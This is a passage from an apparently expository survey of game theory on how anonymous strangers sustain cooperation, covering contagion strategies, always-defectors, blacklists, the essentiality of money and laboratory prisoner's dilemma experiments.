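A public draw that a million strangers all see and obey is a strong assumption, and Ellison also showed how to do without it. People can treat the rounds as, say, 55 separate games, the first of which is played in rounds 1, 56, 111 and so on. A defection in one game has consequences only in that game. Because the rounds of each game are 55 apart, people behave as though they were less patient. Their effective discount factor is 0.999⁵⁵, or about 0.946, the same as with the random draw.

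Punishing is relatively easy to motivate in the prisoner's dilemma because defecting gives a higher immediate payoff, whatever the partner does. *Enforcing Social Norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2014) shows how much contagion depends on this by changing one payoff. Sellers make either a good product or a shoddy one, and buyers choose between an expensive version and a cheap one. A buyer prefers the expensive version if the product is good and the cheap one otherwise. If a buyer meets a shoddy seller in the first round, contagion requires her to buy the cheap version from everyone from then on. But she knows that her next seller is almost certainly honest, so buying the cheap version would cost her money today and lead another seller to make shoddy products. She therefore keeps buying the expensive version. In large enough communities, contagion cannot sustain honest trade in this game at any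 δ.

Deb and González-Díaz's solution begins with a period of trust-building, in which one side resists the temptation to cheat and the other side ignores any cheating it sees. After that, a person who meets a cheat believes that most people are already behaving badly, so punishing is her best response. They think communities of about twenty people are large enough for this to work in most games.

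### A folk theorem for strangers

In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved the much more general result that sufficiently patient strangers can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome in almost any game they might play in pairs. They need no records, conversation or public random draw, and some pairs may meet more often than others. The main restriction is that the two partners' payoffs must not always move together in a fixed relation, since rewarding one partner would then always reward the other.

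The strategies are far more complicated than contagion. Players divide time into long blocks and stand in an imaginary circle. At the start of a block, each player chooses whether her neighbour, the next player in the circle, will do well or badly during it. The strategies make each player indifferent about this choice, so she is willing to base it on how that neighbour behaved in the previous block. Since players cannot speak, they learn how their neighbours behaved by using cooperation and defection as a code. It is hard to imagine a real population doing this, but the theorem shows that anonymity alone does not prevent cooperation.

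The theorem fixes the population and then lets δ approach 1. It also assumes that everyone is rational and that everyone knows this. Cooperation among strangers is very sensitive to that assumption.

### One person who always defects

If one person in a population of a million defects in every round, whatever happens, everyone else would be defecting under a contagion strategy after about twenty rounds, even if no one else had intended to. This also removes Anna's reason to cooperate in the meantime. If she defects too, the collapse starts with two defectors instead of one, so it comes about one round sooner. She gains g in every round until then and loses roughly one round of cooperation.

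Ellison thought that a person who always defects was probably a more important problem in practice than accidental defections, and harder to overcome. Starting over does not solve the problem, because that person makes cooperation collapse again each time.

In game theory, a commitment type is a player who takes the same action whatever the incentives. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proves that when some people might be commitment types who always defect, no strategies can sustain more than a little cooperation in large anonymous populations, however patient people are.

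Suppose there are 10,000 players, and each is independently an always-defector with probability 1 per cent. There will be about 100 always-defectors, with a standard deviation of about 10. Anna is rational, and she considers defecting in every round. If she does, and there are n real always-defectors, everyone else will experience exactly what they would if Anna were a real one too, making n + 1. Whether she brings about a punishment depends on whether 101 defectors would look different enough from 100.

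In the hardest case for Anna, everybody can count the always-defectors perfectly and agrees to abandon cooperation for good if there are more than 100. If Anna imitates the always-defectors, she changes the outcome only if there are exactly 100 others, which has a probability of about 4 per cent. Otherwise cooperation survives or collapses whatever she does. A 4 per cent chance of losing cooperation cannot deter her from earning g more in every round.

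The same limit applies to any other rule. Sugaya and Wolitzky compare the probability distribution of the number of always-defectors with the same distribution shifted up by one. Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions, and equals 4 per cent in this example. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, a rational player's expected payoff in equilibrium can fall short of an always-defector's by at most Δ. If the gap were any larger, rational players would do better by imitating the always-defectors.

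They then need to show that a player who cooperates often would fall further behind than that. This is where they use the idea of a pairwise dominant action. An action is pairwise dominant if, whenever one player takes it and another player takes something else, the first player earns more than the second by at least some amount c, whatever everyone else does. Defection has this property in a randomly matched prisoner's dilemma, because a defector and a cooperator in the same population face practically the same mix of partners. A rational player therefore falls behind by at least c in each round in which she cooperates. Since the total gap has to stay below about Δ, she can cooperate only rarely. Precisely, the share of rounds in which rational players cooperate, with later rounds discounted, is at most

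((1 + c)/c) × Δ.

If g = l = 1, the payoffs run from −1 to 2, so a lead of 1 becomes c = 1/3 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the limit is 4Δ. With 1 per cent always-defectors, it takes these values:

| Population | Always-defectors (mean ± standard deviation) | Δ | Most that rational players can cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 ± 1 | 37% | no limit |
| 10,000 | 100 ± 10 | 4% | 16% of rounds |
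| 1 million | 10,000 ± 100 | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 100 million | 1 million ± 1,000 | 0.04% | 0.16% |

The discount factor δ does not appear in the formula. Earlier anti-folk theorems for large populations fixed δ and let N grow, so for any given N they did not rule out cooperation among sufficiently patient players. Here the order of limits does not matter, and a large population behaves like the continuum even if (1 − δ)N is close to zero.

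What people can observe also matters surprisingly little, since the theorem holds even if everyone sees every action. The announcer from the first section, who named anyone who defected, could deter Anna in a continuum of people who all cooperated. If 100 people always defected, he would name them after the first round, and everybody would defect from the second round on. Anonymity here means that a player's payoff depends only on how many others take each action, not on who they are. People may know who Anna is, but they cannot treat her worse than anyone else. Cooperation is then a public good, and the only way to punish her is to provide less of it to everybody.

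*Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), an earlier draft, shows how severe collective punishment would have to be. Suppose that g = l = 1 and that nobody should want to imitate an always-defector, even after learning exactly how many there are. When there are n + 1 always-defectors, each earns at least twice as much as a cooperator. To keep Anna from becoming the extra one, a cooperator's payoff with n always-defectors must therefore be at least double a cooperator's payoff with n + 1. Each additional always-defector must then at least halve the gains from cooperation, and after 100 halvings almost nothing is left.

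### When the number of defectors is predictable

The theorem requires the distribution of the number of always-defectors to be smooth, meaning that Δ approaches zero as the population grows. This condition concerns how uncertain the number is, not how large it is. It holds if each person is independently an always-defector with some fixed probability, however small. It also holds if that probability is itself uncertain, for example because some societies are more honest than others, as long as people's types are independent once the probability is known.

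Smoothness fails if the expected number of always-defectors stays at one as the population grows, since Δ then stays near 37 per cent. It fails completely if everyone knows that the number is even, because Anna's imitation would make it odd and give her away. More plausibly, people might know the number fairly well. If they were sure that exactly 500 of the 10,000 always defect, a 501st would prove that somebody was cheating. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect that patient players could then cooperate, though they haven't proved it. With l = 1, the cooperators would earn about 0.9 each instead of 1, because one partner in twenty would defect on them. So a population might do better if everyone knows it has exactly 500 defectors than if it has an uncertain number around 100.

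The earlier draft considers how large groups should be. It assumes that the possible gains from trade grow in proportion to group size and that patient people use contagion strategies. Cooperation then lasts only if the group contains no always-defector. If each person is one with probability ε, a group of N people has none with probability (1 − ε)^N. Expected gains are therefore highest in a group of about 1/ε people. With ε at 1 per cent, that is 100 people, with only a 37 per cent chance of having no always-defector. Economists usually explain that people trust only a small circle because they meet outsiders too rarely for future punishment to matter. On that account, trust should spread to everyone as people become more patient. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's account, even perfectly patient people would do better in small groups, which could grow only as always-defectors became rarer.

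Part of the argument also works in games that have no pairwise dominant action. Sugaya and Wolitzky apply their limit on the gap between the payoffs of rational players and commitment types to an industry of N firms that sell the same product. All sell at the same price, which falls linearly as total output rises. Some firms, perhaps unaware that the others are trying to collude, always produce what they would without collusion. If the number of these firms has a smooth distribution, the industry's total profit approaches zero as N grows, at any δ. The maple syrup cartel in Quebec avoids this problem because it can impound an individual producer's syrup, so it does not have to punish everybody by letting the price fall.

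The result for the prisoner's dilemma also holds when some pairs are somewhat more likely to meet than others, up to about 1.4 times as likely if g = 1. Beyond that, the proof may fail because a cooperator who meets other cooperators unusually often could earn more than a defector.

### Accidental defections

Kandori thought contagion was fragile, because it punishes innocent people and because a little noise makes cooperation break down throughout the community. He suggested this might be the main reason such norms are rare. Ellison disagreed, and showed that a version of contagion survives if each person defects by accident with a small probability in each round, and that people still get nearly all the benefits of cooperation.

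Both are right, but about different cases. Take 1,000 people with g = 1 and δ = 0.99, who use a public random draw to end punishments. If the punishment is only just severe enough to deter Anna, it has a 6 per cent chance of ending in each round and lasts about 17 rounds on average. Suppose each person defects by accident once in a million rounds. Someone then defects by accident about once every thousand rounds, and punishments take up less than 2 per cent of the time. But if each person does so once in a hundred rounds, there are about ten accidental defections in every round. Cooperation then breaks down almost as soon as it resumes, and Anna's own defection makes hardly any difference.

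Ellison's result therefore holds when the population is fixed and the noise becomes small. Sugaya and Wolitzky note in their 2021 article that contagion breaks down if the noise is fixed and the population grows. How patient people would have to be for some other strategy to work in that case is an open question. Accidents give Anna less cover than commitment types do, because somebody who has defected fifty times in a row is almost certainly not doing it by accident. A strategy might still respond to persistent defectors, as long as people can work out that such defectors exist.

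The two kinds of defection also differ in how much a very small probability matters. For a fixed population, a one-in-a-billion probability of an always-defector is as harmless as a rare accident, because most likely there isn't one. Always-defectors become a problem when N is large enough for their expected number to reach one. For accidents, the comparable point comes when somebody slips at least once during a punishment.

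### When people recognise one another

Real people can usually tell their partners apart, so they can punish only the person who defected. In *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky study a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone observes and remembers whom they meet, and each person has a fixed probability of being someone who always defects. If (1 − δ)N is close to zero, each pair meets often enough for their future together to matter. Cooperation is then easy because each pair plays its own private game, and someone who always defects spoils only his own games.

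If (1 − δ)N is large, Bob will hardly ever meet Anna again, so his own revenge does not deter her. Other people must punish her for what she did to Bob, and they must single her out, because collective punishment is useless when some people always defect. They therefore need to know who defected, but they learn this too slowly. In each round a person learns only whether his partner cooperated or defected, which is one bit of information. To tell the cheats from the honest people in a population of N, he needs a number of bits proportional to N, and so a number of rounds proportional to N. By then the punishment is too far away to matter to Anna.

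The proof has to rule out codes that might pack information about many people into a single bit. Sugaya and Wolitzky do this with a result from information theory. They treat the N people's types as votes on the k bits that Bob receives. When k = 1, the votes have the most influence under majority rule, where each is pivotal with probability roughly 1/√N. With k bits, they have the most influence when the voters are split into k groups with a majority vote in each, which raises the probability to roughly √(k/N). The average person's type therefore has little effect on what Bob knows until k is comparable to N.

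The resulting bound on cooperation is proportional to 1/√((1 − δ)N). With g = l = 1, δ = 0.99 and 1 per cent of players who always defect, rational players cooperate in at most 23 per cent of rounds in a population of a million and at most 0.3 per cent in one of eight billion. At that δ, personal punishment works for only about 100 people, and the bound gives little information about populations between a hundred and several tens of thousands. Partial cooperation is possible when (1 − δ)N stays constant as N grows.

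Cooperation would still disappear when (1 − δ)N/K is large, even if each person also saw the latest actions of K randomly chosen people in every round or learned roughly how many people had cooperated. Information about the partner a person is about to face is much more useful. In some models of records, it can support cooperation even in an infinite population.

### What talking adds

Conversation changes the answer because people can exchange a lot of information in one meeting. Sugaya and Wolitzky suppose that partners talk before they play, that talking does not directly affect payoffs, and that nobody can verify what the other says. Each person keeps a blacklist of everyone who she believes has defected against a rational player. Partners share their lists when they meet, and each defects only against people on her own list. If Anna defects against Bob, he adds her to his list, and her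 name spreads as fast as defection spreads under contagion. Anna cannot stop this by keeping quiet, because others pass her name on.

People have no reason to lie about their lists, because nobody's list contains her own name and what she tells her partner about third parties does not affect how anyone treats her. Cooperation therefore becomes possible when (1 − δ) log N is small, as it was under contagion, and always-defectors no longer ruin it because people punish them individually. A person can talk with some people and trade with others, as long as she does both often enough.

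Blacklists are not quite an equilibrium. In a very unlikely case, a rational player learns that nearly everyone else always defects. She will hardly ever meet the few other rational players, so she has little reason to cooperate with them when she does. Other players may then worry that their partners have reached this conclusion, or that their partners suspect them of having reached it, and cooperation could break down even when nearly everyone is rational. Sugaya and Wolitzky first use an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

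They also construct an exact equilibrium in which all rational players cooperate in the first round. The population then establishes through conversation how many people cooperated, and the rational players continue only if the number is high enough. Each piece of news carries the names of everyone who has passed it on, so people can check Anna's conduct through a chain that does not include her. If a player defects because she wrongly concludes that too few people cooperated, the others can confirm that she had good reason and do not punish her.

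*Cooperation and Community Responsibility* (Deb, 2020) shows that talking can make cooperation possible even among strangers who cannot recognise one another. They announce a name before each transaction, and if they are patient enough, they can cooperate even though nobody can check whether the names are genuine.

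## Why strangers use money

Blacklists and names work only if people pass information on. Strangers who know nothing about one another can still trade if they use money, and economists have built models to explain why.

Suppose a continuum of people consists of three equally large groups. One group makes wine and wants cigarettes, another makes paper and wants wine, and the third makes cigarettes and wants paper. Making a good lowers a person's utility by 0.2, and consuming a good they want raises it by 1. Goods spoil at once if nobody consumes them. People meet in random pairs each round.

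Anna makes wine. Any partner who wants wine can make only paper, which she doesn't want, so they cannot barter. If everybody gave their partners what they wanted, each person would give in a third of rounds and receive in a third, gaining about 0.27 a round on average. But Anna loses 0.2 today by giving, and under informational independence, her choice won't affect how anyone she meets later treats her. She therefore refuses at any δ below 1, and so does everyone else.

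### What a token changes

Kiyotaki and Wright introduced the standard model of this problem in *On money as a medium of exchange* (1989). They found equilibria in which people accept intrinsically worthless currency for goods, and showed that introducing the currency can raise welfare. In *Money Is Memory* (2026), Dentler works through a simple version with the numbers above. Half the people start with one token each, nobody can hold more than one, and token holders cannot produce.

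Anna can spend a token when she meets a cigarette maker who has none, which happens in one round out of six. Write V₁ for her expected lifetime payoff with a token and V₀ for her payoff without one. Then

V₁ = (1/6)(1 + δV₀) + (5/6)δV₁

V₀ = (1/6)(−0.2 + δV₁) + (5/6)δV₀

Subtracting one equation from the other gives V₁ − V₀ = 1.2/(6 − 4δ). Anna gives up her wine for a token if δ(V₁ − V₀) is at least 0.2, which is true when δ ≥ 0.6.

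The proof in the first section that Anna plays myopically assumed that her choice today affects her future only through what others observe of it. A token affects her future directly, because she takes it with her. The cigarette maker doesn't need to know who she is or what she has done. He accepts the token because he expects somebody else to accept it from him. If he didn't expect that, he would refuse it, so there is also an equilibrium in which tokens are worthless and nobody produces.

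Economists call money essential if people can reach better outcomes with it than in any equilibrium without it. Money is essential in this continuum because nobody produces without it. For finite populations, *The Essentiality of Money in Environments with Centralized Trade* (Araujo, Camargo and colleagues, 2011) cites Araujo's earlier result that, for any given level of patience, nobody produces without money once the population is large enough.

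A population may have to be enormous before strangers need money to trade. Even in very large populations, patient people can be deterred from refusing to give by the threat of contagion, in which one refusal leads to others until gift-giving breaks down, provided that people would carry out the threat. In those populations, assuming a continuum of agents makes money look essential when gifts might be enough.

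### Money in place of a record

Kocherlakota (1998), in *The Technological Role of Fiat Money*, explains that money replaces knowledge of what people have given others. John has apples and wants bananas, Paul wants apples but has no bananas, and George has bananas. Paul pays John for the apples, and John uses the money to buy bananas from George. Kocherlakota describes the same events as gifts. John gives Paul apples, George gives John bananas, and the money only shows George that John has made his gift. If George already knew this, he could give John the bananas without seeing any money.

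The general argument starts with an economy that uses money and replaces the money with a public record of all past transactions. Nobody gains any new power to enforce promises. Each person has an imaginary balance that rises when she gives and falls when she receives, and others give to her only if her balance would have let her buy with money. In Dentler's example, everyone who starts with a token is labelled "good" and everyone else "bad". A bad producer gives to a good consumer, and the two swap labels. Being good is worth V₁ and being bad is worth V₀, the same as having or lacking a token, so anyone who would have sold for a token is willing to give for a good label.

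Kocherlakota's *Money is Memory* (1996) defines memory as knowing the full histories of everyone a person has had direct or indirect contact with. It proves that people can use memory to reach any outcome they can reach with money. The reverse is true only in some economies.

In the example with wine and cigarettes, memory is better than money. People can agree that everyone always gives, and that all giving stops if anyone refuses. This requires a δ of only 0.43. At δ = 0.7, both arrangements work. Everyone's lifetime payoff is 0.89 with memory, while with money it is 0.41 for people who hold a token and 0.03 for those who don't. The average payoff with money is a quarter of the payoff with memory, because a sale requires a buyer with a token and a seller without one, and only a quarter of possible gifts meet both conditions. Letting people hold more than one token would narrow the gap.

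Kocherlakota mentions an exception to the claim that memory can always replace money. Someone with an inherited risk of heart disease may be unable to buy health insurance if the insurer can see every medical purchase she has ever made. The insurer would learn much less from her money. His theorem therefore leaves out private information about people's permanent characteristics.

### A market in which everyone can see

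Kocherlakota's argument implies that money is essential only if people have no other way to learn enough about the past. The best-known challenge to monetary models concerns a model in which people may have another way to do so.

Search models become hard to solve when money is divisible, because people with different luck end up with different amounts of it. In *A Unified Framework for Monetary Theory and Policy Analysis* (2004), Lagos and Wright avoided this by adding a market that everyone attends after each round of random pairs, where people can bring their money holdings back to the same level. They still assumed that money is essential because the pairs are anonymous, even though the whole population now meets regularly.

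*Anonymous Markets and Monetary Trading* (Aliprantis, Camera and Puzzello, 2007) removes money from this model and asks whether people could manage without it. The population is infinite, with one person for each whole number. In odd periods, each person is paired with probability α, and a coin flip decides which partner can produce for the other. In even periods, everyone meets in one market, where each person produces and consumes the average of what the others produced. People can't recognise one another or talk, and nobody can force anyone to produce. But they see every individual action in their own group, and in even periods that group is the whole population.

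Aliprantis and colleagues call this strategy altruistic. It is a contagion strategy in which cooperating means producing the efficient amount. If Anna refuses to produce for Bob, neither of them produces in the next market. Everyone in that market sees this, and all production stops for good.

For a numerical example, let c units cost their producer c and be worth 2√c to the consumer. The efficient amount is then one unit, which costs 1 and is worth 2. If α = 1, Anna's expected gain from trade is 0.5 in each round of pairs and 1 in each market. By refusing Bob she saves 1 today. She then saves another 1 by producing nothing in the market, where she still consumes what others produce, and after that she gets nothing. If people discount only between one market and the next round of pairs, as in the original model, she cooperates when

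1.5 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2,

or δ ≥ 4/7, which is about 0.57. The size of the population does not appear in this condition, because one market is enough to spread the news to everyone.

Bob also has no reason to hold back from punishing. In the prisoner's dilemma among strangers, he might have kept cooperating to slow the collapse of cooperation. Here Anna will produce nothing in the market anyway, and everyone will see it, so Bob would lose by producing and would not prevent the collapse.

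Aliprantis and colleagues also let the market open at random after a round of pairs, and patient people can still do without money as long as the probability that it opens is above zero. In the numerical example, with people now discounting every round, the δ they need to do without money is about 0.76 if the market always follows a round of pairs, 0.93 if it takes ten rounds to open on average, and 0.99 if it takes a hundred. As the average delay grows without limit, the model turns into the usual search model and money becomes essential again.

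This result is consistent with the continuum's logic, because Anna still has no effect on the average. Aliprantis and colleagues say their theorem also holds for an uncountable population, provided that people can observe individual actions. The market has the same effect as the announcer in the first section, except that people learn only that somebody refused, not who, so everyone is punished. One person who never produced, whatever the incentives, would end all trade at the first market.

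Aliprantis and colleagues also argue that removing money improves efficiency. In the monetary version, people pay for goods with money they have held since the last market. Because they are impatient, they hold too little money and so buy too little. In the numerical example, with constant prices, competitive trade and δ = 0.9, a buyer in a pair gets about 0.67 units instead of 1. A government could correct this by shrinking the money supply, but that would require taxes, which the model rules out because nobody can enforce them. However, *Coalition-Proof Trade and the Friedman Rule in the Lagos-Wright Model* (Hu, Kennan and Wallace, 2007) shows that sufficiently patient people can reach the efficient outcome with money and without taxes if they can use other trading rules. Money then doesn't reduce efficiency, though it still isn't essential if people can see one another's actions.

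### Noise and prices

The result depends on perfect observation. Aliprantis, Camera and Puzzello (2007) acknowledge in *Contagion Equilibria in a Monetary Model* that a little noise in observing individuals would bring back equilibria like those of a continuum in which nobody sees individual behaviour. With infinitely many traders, any fixed chance of error ends trade at once, as with accidental defections among strangers, unless people learn to ignore apparent refusals, including Anna's.

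Lagos and Wright replied in *When is Money Essential?* (2007). According to Araujo and colleagues, Lagos and Wright argued that the criticism does not apply because people in the Lagos–Wright model see only prices in the market.

Araujo and colleagues tested this reply with finite populations. In their market, each type of good has its own trading post, and its price is the total of the bids divided by the quantity that people bring. Usually everyone brings the efficient quantity and bids an equal amount, so every price is exactly 1. If Anna refuses to produce for Bob, the strategy requires both of them to bring as much as they can to the next market and bid nothing. This moves prices in a way that no single person could imitate, and everyone else carries on trading. Any other unexpected price makes everybody stop trading for good. Bob plays his part because trade would end if he didn't.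 Anna's punishment is to work hard in one market for no return, which deters her if she dislikes that work at least as much as producing for Bob.

The δ needed to trade without money does not depend on the population size, so money is inessential in a population of ten or ten billion. In a continuum, however, two people cannot move a price, so money is essential. This difference depends on people observing an aggregate exactly, as in Uhlig's insurance contract.

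Araujo and colleagues then made output at each post vary at random. Suppose output varies by up to 10 per cent in either direction, with every value in that range equally likely. If one buyer withholds her bid, the others can be sure that something is wrong only if the price falls outside its normal range. This happens 55 per cent of the time if a post has 10 buyers, about 0.5 per cent of the time if it has 1,000, and about once in 180,000 markets if it has a million.

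If the number of posts stays fixed while the population grows, the efficient outcome eventually becomes impossible without money for any given discount factor δ. If the number of posts grows in proportion to the population, sufficiently patient people can reach the efficient outcome at any population size. Population size therefore matters less than the number of people who trade each good. Even with a fixed number of posts, patient people could keep trade in pairs efficient by leaving a few posts almost empty, so that one person's trades there would stand out, but they would give up some of the gains from trade in the market. Lagos and Wright's assumption is therefore reasonable for busy markets, provided that people don't also keep nearly empty ones for signalling.

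### Markets of complete strangers

Aliprantis and colleagues also show how to build a model with large markets in which money is essential even though people see everything that happens in front of them. Such a model has to prevent information from spreading between markets.

An economy is informationally isolated if people who trade together never have a direct or indirect contact in common. This condition extends Karavaev's strong anonymity to groups of any size, and it guarantees informational independence. The condition depends only on who meets whom, not on whether people can recognise one another or remember everything.

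The method starts with traders 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the first period, the odd numbers form one market, twice the odd numbers (2, 6, 10, …) form another, four times the odd numbers (4, 12, 20, …) form a third, and so on without end. Each of these sets of traders is a block. In the second period, the blocks are combined in the same pattern, so that blocks 1, 3, 5 and so on make up one larger block, and blocks 2, 6, 10 and so on make up another. Each new market takes exactly one trader from each old block in its larger block. Anna's earlier contacts all come from her own old block, while her new partners and their earlier contacts all come from other blocks. Repeating this step gives her infinitely many new partners in every period, none of whom shares a past contact with her.

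Without money, the only equilibrium in this economy is for nobody to produce. Money is therefore essential, even though there are no random pairs and every market is infinitely large. Money is useful in these models because information cannot spread freely, and random pairing is only one way to limit its spread.

In a finite population, isolation ends even sooner in large groups than in pairs. If N people trade in groups of m, it lasts at most log N / log m rounds, which is only three rounds for eight billion people in markets of 1,000. The design shows that money can be essential in large markets, but it is a poor approximation to any real population that trades in large markets for long. In such a population, people stay isolated only if they fail to notice or pass on what others do.

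### Credit among neighbours

Most real communities keep some records and lack others. Jin and Temzelides model this in *On the Local Interaction of Money and Credit* (1998) with villages arranged around a circle. Each village contains a continuum of people, who are more likely to meet people from nearby villages than from distant ones. Villagers learn what happens to their neighbours but not what happens elsewhere. If Anna refuses to give to a man from another village, he tells his neighbours, and the two villages never trade with each other again.

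Anna is still one point in a continuum and will almost certainly never meet that man again. But his village has positive size, so she will meet its people repeatedly, and all of them will know that someone from her village refused. With the costs and values of the wine example, and without money, this deters her from refusing at δ = 0.95 if she meets people from that village at least once every 25 rounds or so. At δ = 0.99, once in about 130 rounds is enough. Jin and Temzelides find conditions under which people give on credit to those from nearby villages and use money with everyone farther away. Better transport increases the use of money because people meet others from distant villages more often, while better records let people use credit with villages farther away.

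In medieval England and Wales, villagers lent to one another in small amounts, and most trade took place within six or seven miles. The historian David Farmer thought such lending could not have served an international fair or a port, where traders could not wait for the next court session to recover a debt.

All these models are about whether an efficient equilibrium without money exists, not whether people would find it. Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020), in *Cooperation among strangers with and without a monetary system*, point out that monetary theorists tacitly assume people will coordinate on the efficient equilibrium whenever there is one. If people don't, they may use money even where it is inessential in theory, as groups of strangers in the laboratory have done with worthless tokens.

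## Laboratory groups of strangers

Economists can test in a laboratory whether people find an efficient equilibrium when one exists. They pair students anonymously and at random each round over a computer network, and a random draw after each round decides whether the game continues. If it continues with probability 0.9, a student who cares only about expected earnings should weigh future rounds like a player with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 in an endless game.

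Most laboratory groups of strangers have 14 members or fewer. Defection can spread to everyone in four or five rounds, so contagion strategies can usually sustain cooperation. Subjects who defect anyway are behaving as economists predict for a continuum of agents.

### Fixed partners and changing partners

Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, had groups of 14 or 6 undergraduates play the prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.9. Two cooperators earned 20 cents each and two defectors 10 cents each, while a lone defector earned 30 cents and his partner earned nothing, so g and l both equal 1. Some groups kept the same partners for a whole game, and others drew new partners every round. Duffy and Ochs checked that contagion is an equilibrium with these payoffs for every even-sized group of up to 30. Each session lasted about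 100 rounds, divided into about ten games. The table shows how often subjects cooperated.

| Group size and pairing | First round of the session | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, fixed partners | 48.2% | 46.2% | 63.4% |
| 14, new partners each round | 42.9% | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| 6, fixed partners | 50.0% | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| 6, new partners each round | 55.6% | 17.8% | 12.1% |

Subjects cooperated at similar rates at first with fixed and random partners, and the rates diverged as they gained experience. When Duffy and Ochs switched groups of 14 from fixed to random partners partway through a session, cooperation collapsed immediately, and it rose immediately in groups that switched the other way. With random partners, groups of six cooperated a little more than groups of 14, but with only three or four sessions of each the difference is not statistically significant.

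Subjects cooperated a little more when they had some information about their partners. In groups of 14 with changing partners, subjects cooperated in 7.5 per cent of rounds overall. They cooperated in 17.3 per cent when they could see what their new partner had done in the previous round, and in 17.6 per cent when they instead saw the average payoff in the partner's last pair. Only the second increase is statistically significant.

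### Groups of four

Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, found far more cooperation than Duffy and Ochs. Their subjects played in groups of four, with a continuation probability of 0.95. Two cooperators earned 25 points each and two defectors earned 10 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 30 and the cooperator 5. The temptation to defect was therefore weaker than in Duffy and Ochs's game, with g and l both equal to one third. Each subject played five games and never shared a group with the same person twice. Subjects cooperated 59.5 per cent of the time overall, rising from 55.2 per cent in the first two games to 66.5 per cent in the last two.

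Camera and Casari also ran sessions with groups of 14, using the same payoffs and continuation probability but only one game. Cooperation averaged 23.6 per cent, less than half the rate in the first two games of the smaller groups.

This comparison is imperfect because the threat of contagion is not credible in the larger groups. A person who cooperates once more after meeting the first defection slows the collapse of cooperation, and Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, calculated what she gains by doing so. In a population of 12 paired at random, with δ = 0.95, she can expect to meet at least 0.29 more cooperators, after discounting. Each is worth 4/3 to her with Camera and Casari's payoffs, so she gains at least 0.39 and gives up only 1/3. She would rather not punish, and the same is probably true with 14 people. Cooperation would then need a milder punishment,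 such as Ellison's, which ends at random. In groups of four, punishing is the best response at any δ, so this problem does not arise.

### Whom people punish

Contagion also requires Bob to defect against David, who has done nothing wrong. Camera and Casari's other sessions suggest that people are reluctant to do this. In one version, subjects in groups of four could see every action in the group but not who had taken it. Punishing everybody as soon as anyone defected would have been a stronger threat than contagion. But subjects reacted much more to a defection by their own partner than to one elsewhere in the group, and cooperation was no higher than before, at 58.6 per cent.

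In another version, subjects could also see who had done what, and cooperation rose to 81.5 per cent. They mostly defected only against people who had cheated them personally, and kept cooperating with people who had cheated others.

In a third version, subjects stayed anonymous but could pay 5 points to take 10 points from their partner after seeing his choice. A selfish player would never pay, since the payment brings her nothing. Cooperators who met a defector paid 58 per cent of the time, and cooperation averaged 74.2 per cent. Paying seems to have replaced defecting as a way to express displeasure. After meeting a defector, cooperators cooperated again in the next round 75.5 per cent of the time if they had paid and 46.7 per cent of the time if they had not.

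When subjects had neither information nor fines, those who met a defector cooperated much less often afterwards and showed little sign of forgiving within five rounds. This is roughly the behaviour contagion requires, but Camera and Casari estimate that about 40 per cent of individual actions did not fit it. Camera, Casari and Bigoni ran another experiment with anonymous strangers in 2012 and, according to Duffy and Xie, found wide differences between the strategies individuals used.

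### How much Anna has to trust the others

Differences of this kind matter because Anna does not know which strategies the others will use. Economists call this strategic uncertainty. Suppose each of the others either uses contagion or always defects, and she must choose between the same two strategies. Count mutual defection as 0 a round and mutual cooperation as 1. With a fixed partner in Duffy and Ochs's game, contagion earns her 10 in total if he uses it too and costs her 1 if he always defects. Always defecting earns her 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. If p is the probability that he uses contagion, she should use it when

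10p − (1 − p) ≥ 2p,

or p ≥ 1/9.

With 13 possible partners, a single always-defector is enough to destroy cooperation. Anna does about 4 better with contagion than by always defecting if there are no always-defectors, and about 2 worse if there are one or two. Contagion is therefore worth using only if the chance that all 13 others use it is at least about one in three, which requires each of them to be about 92 per cent likely to use it. The table gives the same calculation for the other groups, with the cooperation rates from the experiments.

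| Group | g and l | δ | How likely each other player must be to use contagion | Observed cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pair | 1 | 0.9 | 11% | 55% |
| 4 | 1/3 | 0.95 | 26% | 60% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.9 | 73% | 15% |
| 14 | 1/3 | 0.95 | 76% | 24% |
| 14 | 1 | 0.9 | 92% | 8% |

Cooperation was common where Anna needs little confidence in the others and rare where she needs a lot. Duffy and Ochs also collected some evidence on how much confidence would be justified. Before three more sessions with changing partners, they asked 42 subjects how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate for them to cooperate too in a single round. Fourteen, a third of them, said they never would. If two thirds of people are willing to cooperate, Anna should cooperate with a fixed partner or in a group of four, but not in the groups of six or 14. This is only a rough check, because people may think differently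 about a repeated game.

The same subjects then forecast, before each round of the repeated games, how many others would cooperate. These forecasts, together with the answers about a single round, correctly predicted 89 per cent of choices. Predicting defection every time would have been more accurate, since subjects defected 96 per cent of the time.

A different explanation is that subjects feel their own actions are negligible. On this view, Anna acts as though her defection would never come back to her, as in a continuum. She would be wrong in a group of 14, because defection reaches nearly everyone within about four rounds, and later rounds carry 66 per cent of the weight at δ = 0.9. Duffy and Ochs interpret their results similarly, suggesting that subjects treat a series of random pairings much like a game played once, as though they understood that changing partners makes cooperation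 hopeless.

### Playing with robots

Duffy and Xie removed the uncertainty about other people by replacing most of them with computer players. Each population had 12 members, and the continuation probability was 0.75. In the first sessions, one human played with 11 robots and was told that they followed a contagion strategy. Duffy and Xie also varied how many players met at once. They scaled the payoffs so that, for every group size, a player who cooperated with a whole group of cooperators earned 1, and a player who defected earned α more than by cooperating.

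| Players who meet each round | Bonus α | Is following contagion worthwhile? | Human cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | yes | 69% |
| 2 | 0.5 | no | 36% |
| 3 | 0.6 | no | 44% |
| 6 | 0.5 | yes | 80% |
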